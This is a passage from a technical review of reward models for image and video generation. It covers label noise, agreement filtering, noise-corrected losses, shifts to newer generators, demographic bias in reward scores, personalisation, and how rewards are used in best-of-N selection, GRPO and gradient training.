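This model assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models are trained networks, which learn features that carry over to new answers. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the model's explanation of it.

With noisy labels, the same curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. This agrees with the paper's theory that random errors don't change how the gain grows once there are enough data. But the fit only tests the curve's shape, and noise could lower the gain at every size without changing that shape.

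If annotators flipped 33.6% of labels at random on every kind of pair, a model would need about nine times as many labels as it would without the flips. The increase in this experiment is probably smaller, because Bradley–Terry labels are wrong mostly when two answers have similar scores, and choosing the worse answer then makes little difference.

The simulated judge leaves out differences of taste and shared blind spots, which more data can't fix. The researchers also added prompts in blocks of 300 pairs, so part of the gain from more data may come from covering more prompts. They trained each model on every pair only once, which gave it little opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

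### More labels for images and videos

Ma and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on each of three older datasets, and on the mixture of 1.5 million pairs they used for HPSv3. The table compares its accuracy on each older dataset's own test with that of the reward model the dataset's creators trained in 2023.

| Dataset | Original model from 2023 | 7B model, this dataset only | 7B model, full mixture |
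|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 83.3% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

When trained only on the older labels, the much newer backbone was hardly better than the 2023 models, and it was slightly worse on HPDv2. The limit that noise in the tests places on scores can't fully explain this, because the same 7B model scored higher on all three tests after training on the mixture. The older training data therefore seems to have limited its accuracy, although better training settings for each dataset might also have helped.

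More labels of the same kind do not explain the improvement, because the mixture contains only 350,000 of the 584,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic's full training set and only 250,000 pairs from HPDv2, which a filtering model helped to select. The mixture also adds many pairs from other sources, so the gain could come from quantity, wider coverage or cleaner labels. The gain on Pick-a-Pic is uncertain, because it is only 11 more correct answers.

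Developers can also create more pairs without collecting more judgements, but this seems to improve accuracy little. A hundred videos marked "pass" and a hundred marked "fail" give 10,000 pairs if each pass is paired with each fail. Lian and colleagues trained one video reward model on pairs from the same prompt, one on pairs from different prompts, and one on both datasets. For physics and deformed subjects, their accuracy on videos from familiar generators was 76.8%, 76.7% and 76.1%, respectively. Combining the datasets didn't improve accuracy on videos from other generators either. Pairing across prompts is still useful because it lets developers use prompts with only one video.

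In *HPSv3++*, the largest gain on the HPDv3 test came without new human labels. A version of HPSv3 with the newer Qwen3-VL backbone scored 77.6%. Further training on 191,466 new human-labelled pairs, all from one recent generator, lowered that score to 76.5% but considerably raised accuracy on the new dataset's own test. A second stage raised the HPDv3 score to 86.7%. This stage reused some of the human labels and added unlabelled images from several generators and a loss that ranks images from different generators against each other.

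This gain may come partly from learning which generators usually win, because many pairs in the HPDv3 test also compare images from different generators. A model could learn this without getting better at comparing two images from the same generator, so the result doesn't show that unlabelled images can replace human judgements in general.

### Asking an easier question

A developer can also reduce errors by changing what annotators have to decide. Lian and colleagues asked five people to judge some videos individually, as pass or fail, and to compare others in pairs:

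| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.494 | 0.493 | 77.3% |
| Comparing two videos | 0.352 | 0.349 | 54.7% |

The annotators agreed more when judging individual videos than when comparing two, but the raw agreement figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks had different numbers of possible answers. The kappa and raw agreement figures imply a chance agreement of 55% for pass or fail and 30% for comparisons. Chance agreement can't fall below 33% with three possible answers, so the comparison task must have had at least four, perhaps including separate answers for "both good" and "both bad". Some of the disagreement may then be about whether two similar videos count as a tie.

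The sample also seems to have been small. Alpha and kappa differ only by a correction for sample size, and the published values are consistent with about 75 individual videos and 60 pairs. With so few items, each statistic could easily be off by 0.05 or more, so the advantage of pass-or-fail labels is plausible but uncertain.

Another reason pass-or-fail labels could produce good training pairs is that most labeling errors create pairs with no clear winner, which do less damage than pairs in the wrong order. If two people agree on 77.3% of videos and all their disagreement is random error, each person mislabels about 13% of videos. If half of the videos also deserve to pass, a pair built from one "pass" and one "fail" has the right order 76% of the time. In 23% of pairs, one label is wrong and both videos belong in the same category. Only 2% of pairs are reversed, because that takes two mistakes.

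However, the format loses some information, because annotators can't record that one passing video is much better than another. Lian and colleagues also never trained a reward model on the pairwise labels, so their experiment shows better agreement but doesn't test whether preference accuracy improves.

*HPDv3++* also made the comparison easier, by asking annotators to choose the best and worst of six images and using those two as a preference pair (*HPSv3++*, appendix). If image quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of six are on average 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two randomly chosen images. This larger gap should produce cleaner labels. However, the procedure also makes the test easier, because the test pairs are chosen the same way, and it leaves close comparisons out of the training data.

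Ratings on a scale keep more information than pass-or-fail labels. If each rating is one step too high 15% of the time and one step too low 15% of the time, two images that deserve a 3 and a 2 are reversed in 2% of cases and tied in 21%. Two images that deserve a 4 and a 1 are never reversed, so a developer can give more weight to pairs with a large gap. But annotators have to agree on what each step means, and sometimes they don't. Lian and colleagues cite an agreement score (kappa) below 0.1 from one annotation trial for VideoScore, an earlier video reward model trained on ratings.

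Asking raters more detailed questions doesn't necessarily make a reward model more accurate. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 images by DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted specific attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined these predictions into an overall score.

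The model that learned only the overall rating predicted people's ratings better than the one that used detailed labels, although the researchers had expected detailed labels to help most when there were few training examples. If every label cost the same, the detailed approach was also worse for a given budget.

A vision-language model called PaLI supplied the attribute labels, so this experiment did not test detailed human feedback. The two-step design also based the overall score only on those attributes, which meant the score could not reflect anything else that people cared about. In a separate experiment with a synthetic target and known attributes, the detailed labels helped. Collins and colleagues show that the list of attributes and the model that uses them matter as much as the level of detail, at least with the models of that time.

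### Keeping only labels that people agree on

A developer can also ask many people the same question about each pair and discard the pairs on which they disagree. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for HPDv3, but say they trained HPSv3 on pairs with a "confidence" above 95%.

Confidence and the share of annotators who agree are different measures. In one of the paper's examples, 8 of 9 people (88.9%) chose the same image, and the pair has a confidence of 98%. In another, 18 of 19 people (94.7%) agreed, but the confidence is only 95%. Confidence may take each annotator's reliability into account, but the paper gives no formula. The first pair would pass a 90% threshold on confidence but fail one on the share of votes, so it is unclear exactly which pairs the researchers removed.

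An agreement threshold changes the mix of pairs as well as the number of errors. Suppose ten people vote on each pair and the developer keeps the pairs on which at least nine agree. This keeps 91% of the pairs that split people 95–5, but only 38% of those that split them 80–20 and 9% of those that split them 65–35. The remaining labels cover few close comparisons. A model trained on them also can't learn from the votes that some pairs divide people, because the filter has removed most of the evidence.

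Such a filter is expensive too. HPSv3's training data include 652,000 pairs that passed it, each with at least nine votes, for a total of at least 5.9 million votes. By the earlier arithmetic, single votes on many more pairs would have been a better use of the money if random errors were the only problem. The paper doesn't compare the model with the same model trained on unfiltered votes, so it's unclear whether the filter improved accuracy.

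### Letting models reject human labels

*HPSv3++* uses a cheaper filter. Two automated judges, HPSv3 and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, check each human label, and the researchers discard a pair only if both disagree with its label. The dataset shrank from about 145,000 pairs to about 95,000 for following the text, and from about 164,000 to about 117,000 for aesthetics. Some of that drop came from prompt cleaning and the removal of duplicates, so these totals don't show how many labels the judges rejected.

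Discarding a human label only when both judges disagree with it protects many correct labels, but the filter can still discard more correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose 10% of human labels are wrong, and each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. The filter then discards 13% of the pairs and reduces the error rate to about 6%, but 62% of the discarded labels are correct. If the judges share weaknesses, which is likely, since HPSv3 is also built on a Qwen model, they will reject even more correct labels.

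The greater problem is that the test pairs come from the filtered data. The filter never removes a pair on which HPSv3 agrees with the human, so it can only raise HPSv3's measured accuracy. Suppose HPSv3 matches 70% of the raw labels, and the filter removes the 15% of pairs on which both judges disagree with the human. The same model then matches 70 of every 85 remaining labels, or 82%.

The published figures suggest roughly how large this effect could be. HPSv3 scores 73.3% on the final test for following the text. If the filter alone had cut the data from 145,000 pairs to 95,000, HPSv3 would have matched only 48% of the raw labels, which is no better than guessing. Its true agreement with the raw labels is probably between 48% and 73%, because some of the removed pairs were duplicates or had bad prompts.

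Another comparison also suggests that the HPDv3++ test is biased towards the model used to filter it. On HPDv3, the version of HPSv3 with the newer Qwen3-VL backbone was slightly more accurate than the original, at 77.6% against 76.9%. On HPDv3++, it was less accurate, scoring 67.2% for aesthetics and 67.4% for following the text, against 74.5% and 73.3% for the original. The newer version may transfer less well to these images, but filtering the test with the original as a judge would produce the same pattern.

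HPSv3++ may benefit too, since its developers started from a version of HPSv3 and used a backbone from the same family as the other judge. Its scores of 79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for following the text could therefore be higher than they would be on unfiltered labels. The test also leaves out cases where a person noticed a flaw that both judges missed, and those cases could reveal a weakness in the new model. A developer can avoid these problems by filtering only the training data and asking more people about disputed test pairs.

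### Training with doubtful labels

A developer can also keep every label but make the training loss less sensitive to errors. HPSv3 does this by predicting a range of possible scores for each image instead of one number. The range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' curves:

$$P(A \succ B) = \iint \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}\ \mathcal{N}(r_A \mid \mu_A,\sigma_A)\ \mathcal{N}(r_B \mid \mu_B,\sigma_B)\ dr_A\,dr_B$$

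If A's mean score is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are zero, the probability that A wins is 88%. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to about 73%. A label that names B as the winner then produces a loss of about 1.3 instead of 2.1, so a possible mistake has less influence on the model. But each standard deviation belongs to an image, not to a pair or an annotator, so the model can't use it to distinguish a careless click from a real difference in taste.

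Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary one on the same 7B backbone:

| Test | Ordinary loss | Uncertainty-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |

The gain is largest on Pick-a-Pic, where each training label is one user's choice, the kind of label this loss should help with most. But this gain is also small, at only 11 more correct answers on 500 test pairs. If the two models disagreed on 75 of those pairs, the model with the new loss would have been right on 43 and the other on 32, a difference that could easily arise by chance. On the other tests, the improvement was less than a point. HPSv3's training data had already been filtered for agreement, so it may have contained fewer errors for the new loss to handle.

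When several people have voted on a pair, the loss can use the split directly. If a share q chose A, the soft-label loss is

$$L = -q\log P(A \succ B) - (1-q)\log P(B \succ A)$$

With a vote of 6–3, this loss is lowest when A scores 0.69 higher. A loss that uses only the majority's choice would keep pushing the scores apart. Soft labels let the model learn that people disagree, and the developer doesn't have to discard the pair. But with only one vote per pair, q is always 0 or 1 and the loss is the same as before.

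When Lian and colleagues treated pairs of passing videos as ties, they in effect set q to 0.5. This raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.3%. Adding 150,000 pairs of failing videos as ties reduced it to 77.8%, probably because one failing video can be much worse than another. The choice of loss made a larger difference. When they trained the model to predict pass or fail directly, without forming pairs, its accuracy was only 76.0%.

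If the developer knows the rate e of random errors, the loss can also correct for them. Let d be the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, and let L(d) be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde{L}(d) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(d) - e\,L(-d)}{1-2e}$$

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published this kind of correction for classifiers in 2013. Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss the model would have had on clean labels. Suppose e is 20% and the model scores the true winner 1 point higher than the loser. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. Since 80% of the labels are right, the average is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a clean label.

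For preference pairs, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde{L}(d) = L(d) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,d$$

The second term rewards the model for scoring the labelled winner higher, and this reward has no upper limit. A network that can memorise every label could therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing scores further apart, even on pairs with wrong labels. Developers have to prevent this, for example by stopping training early or limiting the size of the scores.

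The correction restores the right score gaps but not the information lost to the errors, so the model still needs the extra labels. Random errors don't change which image should score higher, so the correction may do little for preference accuracy even when it improves the predicted probabilities.

It also depends on a good estimate of e. A developer who calculates e from disagreement between annotators will count differences of taste as errors. If 30% of people prefer B and nobody makes a mistake, setting e to 30% trains the model to predict that everyone prefers A.

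## What happens when the images or the judges differ from those in the data?

Cleaner labels help a reward model with the kinds of comparison in its training data. A stronger generator, a different type of image or a new group of users can require comparisons that the data doesn't contain, and even perfect labels may not determine the right answer to those.

### Two features that always occur together

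Suppose every training pair puts a sharp image with normal hands against a blurry one with deformed hands, and 88% of people choose the sharp one. The best score gap is then 2. If the score is the sum of a weight for sharpness and a weight for normal hands, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the labels equally well. But they lead to very different predictions for new pairs:

| Weight for sharpness | Weight for hands | Sharp with normal hands beats blurry with deformed hands | Sharp with normal hands beats sharp with deformed hands | Sharp with deformed hands beats blurry with normal hands |
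|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 12% |

Collecting a million more labels of the same kind would confirm that the weights add up to 2, but not how that total is divided. A hundred votes would be enough to distinguish the first row from the third if both images in each pair were sharp and only one had deformed hands.

In real data, good features are usually correlated, but not perfectly. In a linear model, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the number of labels needed to separate their weights by about 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99, so more labels of the same kind help, but slowly.

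When the preference labels don't determine how much weight each image feature should get, the weights depend on the reward model's backbone and training method. A network that detects sharpness more easily than extra fingers will probably give sharpness most of the weight. A better backbone can therefore reduce errors that missing data made possible, so it is hard in practice to separate the effects of the data from those of the backbone.

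### Older reward models on newer generators

HPDv2's images come mostly from generators of 2022 and earlier, while HPDv3 adds FLUX.1 dev, Stable Diffusion 3 and other newer ones. Ma and colleagues tested the same reward models on both:

| Reward model | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% | 16.5 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 15.4 |
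| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 14.2 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 18.0 |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% | 19.2 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 8.5 |

Plain CLIP was not trained on preference data and also lost 16.5 points, so outdated preference data may not explain these drops. The HPDv3 pairs are probably harder for reward models in general, because the two images in many pairs are closer in quality. The prompts also differ. Some are captions that a vision-language model wrote for photographs, and CLIP cuts off its text input at 77 tokens, so it may miss the end of a long caption.

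Ma and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model gives a rough estimate of how much the training data matter. When it was trained on HPDv2 alone, its accuracy fell by 15.7 points between the two tests, from 82.3% to 66.6%. When it was trained on the full HPSv3 mixture, its accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The newer data eliminated a little under half of the drop, and harder pairs could explain much of the rest. With CLIP as the backbone, the same mixture did not reduce the drop, although that CLIP model was suspiciously weak in other ways.

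A reward model that is often wrong about single pairs can still help compare generators, because errors partly cancel over many prompts. Ma and colleagues measured how closely each reward model's ranking of generators matched the human ranking. The correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward, but 0.30 for CLIP. Their benchmark has 11 generators, so the smaller differences are uncertain. HPS v2 also gave identical scores to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1 dev, so it could not separate generators of similar quality.

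### Training on a stronger generator's images

*HPSv3++*, from June 2026, tries to fill this gap with labels for images from one strong recent generator, Qwen-Image. The dataset's 212,000 pairs come from about 185,000 prompts, 69% in English and 31% in Chinese. The researchers added many prompts about people, sport and written text, which earlier datasets had neglected. Annotators separately judged how well the images followed the prompt and how good they looked.

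The instructions direct annotators to faults that matter more as generators improve, such as over-smoothed skin, fake logos and implausible contact between bodies. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, so the model can't learn to choose the winner by recognising which generator made it. According to the limitations section, the data leave out specialised uses such as medical images.

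Training on new data alone can make a network forget what it learned before. To prevent this, the researchers calculate two gradients at each step, one from the new pairs and one from HPDv3 pairs. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each weight. Call the new gradient n and the HPDv3 gradient h. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product n · h is negative, the researchers remove the conflicting part of n, which leaves

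$$n - \frac{n \cdot h}{h \cdot h}\, h$$

For example, if the HPDv3 gradient is (1, 0) and the new gradient is (−1, 2), the update uses (0, 2). The model still learns along the second direction without undoing progress along the first. This protects only what the HPDv3 batch measures, and only when the steps are small.

In a second stage, the researchers froze the vision encoder and the language model and added a small network, the capability encoder, which estimates a generator's strength from its images. The reward head uses this estimate to adjust its scores. For this stage, the researchers reused the human labels for aesthetics and added unlabelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1 dev and Qwen-Image.

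The ablations show how accuracy changed with each step:

| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, following the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 with its original backbone | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 with Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| With the new labels | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| With the second stage, capability encoder pretrained and frozen | 77.8% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| With the second stage, capability encoder pretrained and trainable | 81.8% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
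| With the second stage, capability encoder trained from scratch | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The new backbone made almost no difference on HPDv3. The new labels raised accuracy on Qwen-Image pairs by 7.5 points for aesthetics and 12.4 for following the text, as expected from better coverage. However, the aesthetics gain over the original HPSv3 was only 0.2 points. That comparison is unfair to the new version because the original helped to filter the test labels.

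With the new labels, accuracy on HPDv3 fell by 1.1 points despite the protection against forgetting. It might have fallen further without that protection, but no ablation removed it.

Most of the rise to 86.7% depends on how the researchers trained the capability encoder. With a frozen encoder, the second stage added only 1.3 points on HPDv3, even though it also used unlabelled images. Training the encoder from scratch added another 8.9 points. Both versions used the same human labels and the same backbone, so neither can explain the difference between them.

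The second stage also raised accuracy on the HPDv3++ tests, where every image comes from Qwen-Image, so the rise can't be due only to learning which generators usually win. Accuracy on following the text rose by 8.3 points, even though the second stage used no labels for that question. Reporting HPDv3 accuracy separately for same-generator and different-generator pairs would show how much of the rise came from learning which generators usually win.

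Results on other teams' tests are more mixed. HPSv3++ beat HPSv3 by 76.3% to 70.8% on GenAI-Bench and by about one point on both parts of MJ-Bench. It was slightly worse on the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic tests, whose images come from older generators. The GenAI-Bench gain is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the team's own data, but the ablations don't show which step produced it.

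*HPSv3++* also suggests detecting unfamiliar images without labels by measuring how widely the scores spread across several images for one prompt. HPSv3's scores had a standard deviation of 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.79 for Qwen-Image. After training on the new labels, the spread doubled to 5.63 for Qwen-Image but barely changed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A narrow spread may mean that the images are unfamiliar, but it may also mean that a good generator's images are similar in quality. A wider spread doesn't guarantee better rankings either. When the researchers trained the model to spread its scores further, its accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5%.

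### From pictures to posters

Graphic designs differ more from the preference data than a new generator's images do. On TASTE, Zhu and colleagues found that HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPS v2, agreed with the majority of five designers on 54.3% of pairs. PickScore agreed on 52.2%, and an aesthetics predictor trained without prompts agreed on 49.9%. Guessing would agree on 50% of pairs, and another designer would agree on about 62%.

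Preferences for pictures carried over in part, though these averages don't show it. On mood and tone, HPSv2.1 reached 59.0% and PickScore 58.3%. PickScore also scored 56.6% on colour harmony, but 44.6% on whether the layout matched the brief. The aesthetics predictor scored 41.1% on whether the requested text was correct. With 480 pairs, chance would rarely produce a score that far below 50%, so the predictor seems to favour designs with worse text, possibly because attractive designs in this set more often had wrong or missing words.

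Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on a few thousand of the designers' own pairs. It scored 61.1%, much better than HPSv2.1, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of labels. But the two models also have different backbones, and the small network was trained and tested on images from the same four generators, so it could partly have learned which generators designers prefer.

The result also doesn't show the effect of image type alone, because the judges and generators changed too. If HPDv2's contractors judged the TASTE designs, their votes would show whether HPSv2.1 is inaccurate on posters or predicts the taste of people who aren't designers.

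### Do rewards mark down detailed images?

A user who types "a red mug" may get a plain mug or a mug on a carefully lit breakfast table. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models based on CLIP and BLIP give the richer image too low a score. CLIP measures how similar image and text are, so details that the text doesn't mention can make the match worse. They approximate its score as

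$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v) the amount in the image, and I(v;t) the amount they share. If the prompt has 4 units of information and a plain image contains exactly those, the score is 1. Adding 5 units of texture and background to the image lowers the score to 0.67. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is better read as an intuition than as a derivation.

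The measured effect is noticeable for CLIP but tiny for some reward models. When Ba and colleagues expanded the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to produce more detail, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, while the average PickScore fell only from 22.03 to 22.01. That PickScore gap would predict an almost even split in preferences between the two images.

To correct the problem, they asked language models to expand 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and generated a detailed image from each with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They placed each new image above both the chosen and the rejected image from Pick-a-Pic, then trained CLIP on these three-way rankings to produce a new score, ICT (image-contained-text). The table shows how often each model followed the ranking:

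| Model | Chosen above rejected (human choices) | Detailed above chosen | Detailed above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |

PickScore already scored the detailed image higher in most pairs. This seems to contradict the claimed penalty for detail, although the detailed images came from a newer generator than the others and may have scored higher because of their better overall quality. The comparison within Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is a fairer test of detail alone, and it showed a very small penalty.

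ICT's perfect scores are weak evidence of better judgement. All the detailed images came from one generator, so a model could get every pair right by recognising that generator's style. People also never voted on whether the detailed images were better. Experts checked 1,000 samples and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but a user who wanted a plain mug might still prefer the plain image.

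ICT was ten points less accurate than PickScore on the only pairs with human choices. Its training objective probably explains much of this gap. The targets for the two images in each Pick-a-Pic pair come from CLIP's similarity scores, and if CLIP scores the rejected image higher, both images get the same target. These targets agree with only 62.8% of the human choices, so a model that learned them perfectly still wouldn't be good at predicting those choices.

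The backbone, data and objective therefore all affect how reward models score detailed images, but training can reduce the backbone's effect. PickScore and ICT both use CLIP and rank detailed images much higher than plain CLIP does. For PickScore, preference data alone seems to have removed most of CLIP's penalty on these images. ICT changed both the data and the objective, so its results can't show which had the larger effect.

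### Pairs that share an image

Ordinary preference pairs often fail to separate an image's appeal from its match with the prompt. If the more attractive image usually also has the right objects, a reward model can predict which image people prefer from appeal alone. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether reward models check the prompt by showing them one image with two captions, only one of which is correct. Since both captions come with the same image, its appeal can't help the model choose between them.

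| Model | Preference accuracy, ImageReward test | Average of the caption tests | Objects in the right arrangement (Winoground) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without preference training | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 70.5% |

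Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, and so conclude that preference training damaged its ability to check captions. Ma and colleagues, however, name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the backbone, so part of the 12.9-point gap may come from the difference between the two versions of Qwen. The untrained model also scored images differently, using its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image was a good match.

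A controlled experiment by Su and colleagues gives stronger support for the conclusion. They trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ImageReward's labels, and its accuracy on the caption tests fell as it learned to predict preferences. Changing fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the trained weights with the original model's did not help. Training the model's "yes" probability directly preserved most of its ability to check captions but made it about two points less accurate on preferences. The original model could already check captions, so the preference training caused the loss, rather than a lack of capacity.

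Their remedy, CrossPairs, adds training pairs in the same format as the tests. To see why this should work, divide the score for image x and caption c into an appeal term a(x) and a match term m(x, c). The score gap for one image with a correct caption c₁ and a wrong caption c₂ is

$$[a(x) + m(x,c_1)] - [a(x) + m(x,c_2)] = m(x,c_1) - m(x,c_2)$$

Appeal cancels out within each pair, so the model can reduce its loss only by getting better at matching. The example with sharpness and hands lacked pairs like these, which change one feature and hold the other fixed.

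The researchers made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets of questions about images, without collecting new human judgements. They did this by, for instance, changing a count by one, swapping "left" for "right", or exchanging the colours of two objects. They mixed these pairs with 119,765 ordinary ones from ImageReward. The resulting model scored 66.3% on the ImageReward test, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and did much better on the caption tests than the other reward models trained on preferences.

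Some of that improvement may come from practising the test format, but the model was also better at choosing images for prompts with several objects, positions or counts. When Su and colleagues used it to select the best of 50 images from FLUX.1 schnell, 78.1% of its selections were correct, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. A small set of well-chosen pairs corrected a weakness that HPSv3 still had after training on more than a million ordinary pairs.

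This model was trained on ImageReward's own labels, yet its 66.3% on the ImageReward test is no higher than HPSv3's score. This suggests that learning from other annotators is not why newer models' scores on that test have stalled, although this model's small backbone may have lowered its score.

### How rewards treat women and minorities

A reward model can have high preference accuracy and still be biased about the people in an image. Few test pairs show two people who differ only in race or gender, and the annotators may share the bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. If a prompt doesn't mention race or gender, a measure of image quality should give these images about the same score.

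The reward models instead showed consistent differences. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked photos of Black people last. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches the text, ranked images of White people higher for positive descriptions and images of Black people higher for negative ones. For occupation prompts, scores also followed the share of women in each job in US employment statistics.

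Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested using rewards to improve images. Their method adjusts the random noise from which an image starts to raise its reward score, without changing the generator's weights. They used prompts that did not specify race or gender. After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled as White more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black people. More than 39% of the images first labelled female were labelled male after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% after optimisation with CLIP.

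In a separate test with prompts that named the person's race and gender, PickScore made images more sexualised. The share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore also increased exposed skin more than any other reward tested.

Preference labels are probably only one source of these biases. CLIP and VQAScore learned from other kinds of data and still treated groups differently, so pretraining must contribute. PickScore uses a CLIP backbone but sexualised images more than CLIP did, which suggests that the choices of Pick-a-Pic users added to the problem. A language model had removed biased wording from HPDv2's prompts, but HPS was still biased.

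The exact rates depend on classifiers that infer race and gender from appearance and can make mistakes. The experiments also used fast, one-step generators and older reward models, so HPSv3 and its successors may behave differently. A developer could test a newer model with the same matched images and add such images to the training data as ties. More votes from the same annotators on ordinary pairs would not provide these matched comparisons.

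### One score for many tastes

A single score can be accurate for several groups even if some have stronger preferences than others. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another prefer a glossy image to a matte one. Ranking the glossy image higher is the best prediction for both groups, so separate reward models would rank the images the same way.

The problem arises when the groups' majorities prefer different images. Suppose 90% of annotators come from a group in which 80% prefer the glossy image, and the rest come from a group in which 80% prefer the matte one. A single score that favours the glossy image matches 74% of all the annotators' votes, the most any single score could match, but only 20% of the votes in the smaller group. If the product's users are split equally between the two groups, that score matches 50% of their preferences, while a separate score for each group would match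 80%.

There is still a strong case for averaging people's preferences, because each person supplies few labels and some of those are mistakes. Pooling labels made HPS v2 better at predicting individual annotators' choices than other annotators were. Zhu and colleagues also favour a single model for TASTE, although their test for disagreement between groups could have missed two opposed groups. A company that releases one generator to everyone needs a default, and the majority's preference is a reasonable starting point.

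Personal rewards don't have to discard the average. Suppose people choose the glossy image 70% of the time on average, and one user has chosen it in a share x of n votes. A standard estimate of that user's true rate is

$$0.7 + \frac{n}{n+k}\,(x - 0.7)$$

The constant k depends on how much people differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, k is 20. For a user who chooses the glossy image 40% of the time, the estimate is 60% after 10 votes and 45% after 100. The prediction changes from glossy to matte only after more than 40 votes. If people differed more, k would be smaller and the prediction would change after fewer votes.

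This makes the number of labels per person as important as the total. *Personalize at Test Time* used only the most active Pick-a-Pic users, and most users of a new product would have far shorter histories. DesignPref, the dataset of interface designs, is better suited to personal models because it links each choice to the designer who made it and averages about 600 comparisons per designer.

Most datasets can't show which groups' preferences a single score predicts poorly. That would require measuring accuracy separately for each group of judges, with enough people in each group to distinguish a shared taste from one person's habits. In HPDv2, only seven contractors were over 35.

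## How do these limits affect the generators trained on the reward?

Preference accuracy measures how often a reward model is right on ordinary pairs. A generator trained on the reward learns to produce images that score highly, including ones the reward model overrates. An error that barely affects test accuracy can therefore affect much of the generator's output.

### Four ways to use a reward

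Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N images and leaves the generator unchanged. Wu, Gao and colleagues used a more efficient version with Seedream 3.0. Their method starts several images from different noise and drops the least promising ones as the noise is removed. With their largest reward models, this search raised the generator's human-checked score for following prompts from 74.1 to 80.5. Training on the reward raised the score to 84.8.

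Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for image and video generators, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt and the reward model scores them. Each image's advantage is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Doubling every score would not change the advantages.

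Direct gradient training, such as ReFL, uses the reward model's gradient to determine how to change each part of an image to raise the reward. This is efficient, but the gradient can also lead to small changes that raise the reward without improving the picture. Wu, Gao and colleagues trained Seedream this way, using the probability that a new image beats a reference image as the reward. Seedream scored 83.6 when the references were the two best of 16 images and 80.6 when they were the two worst.

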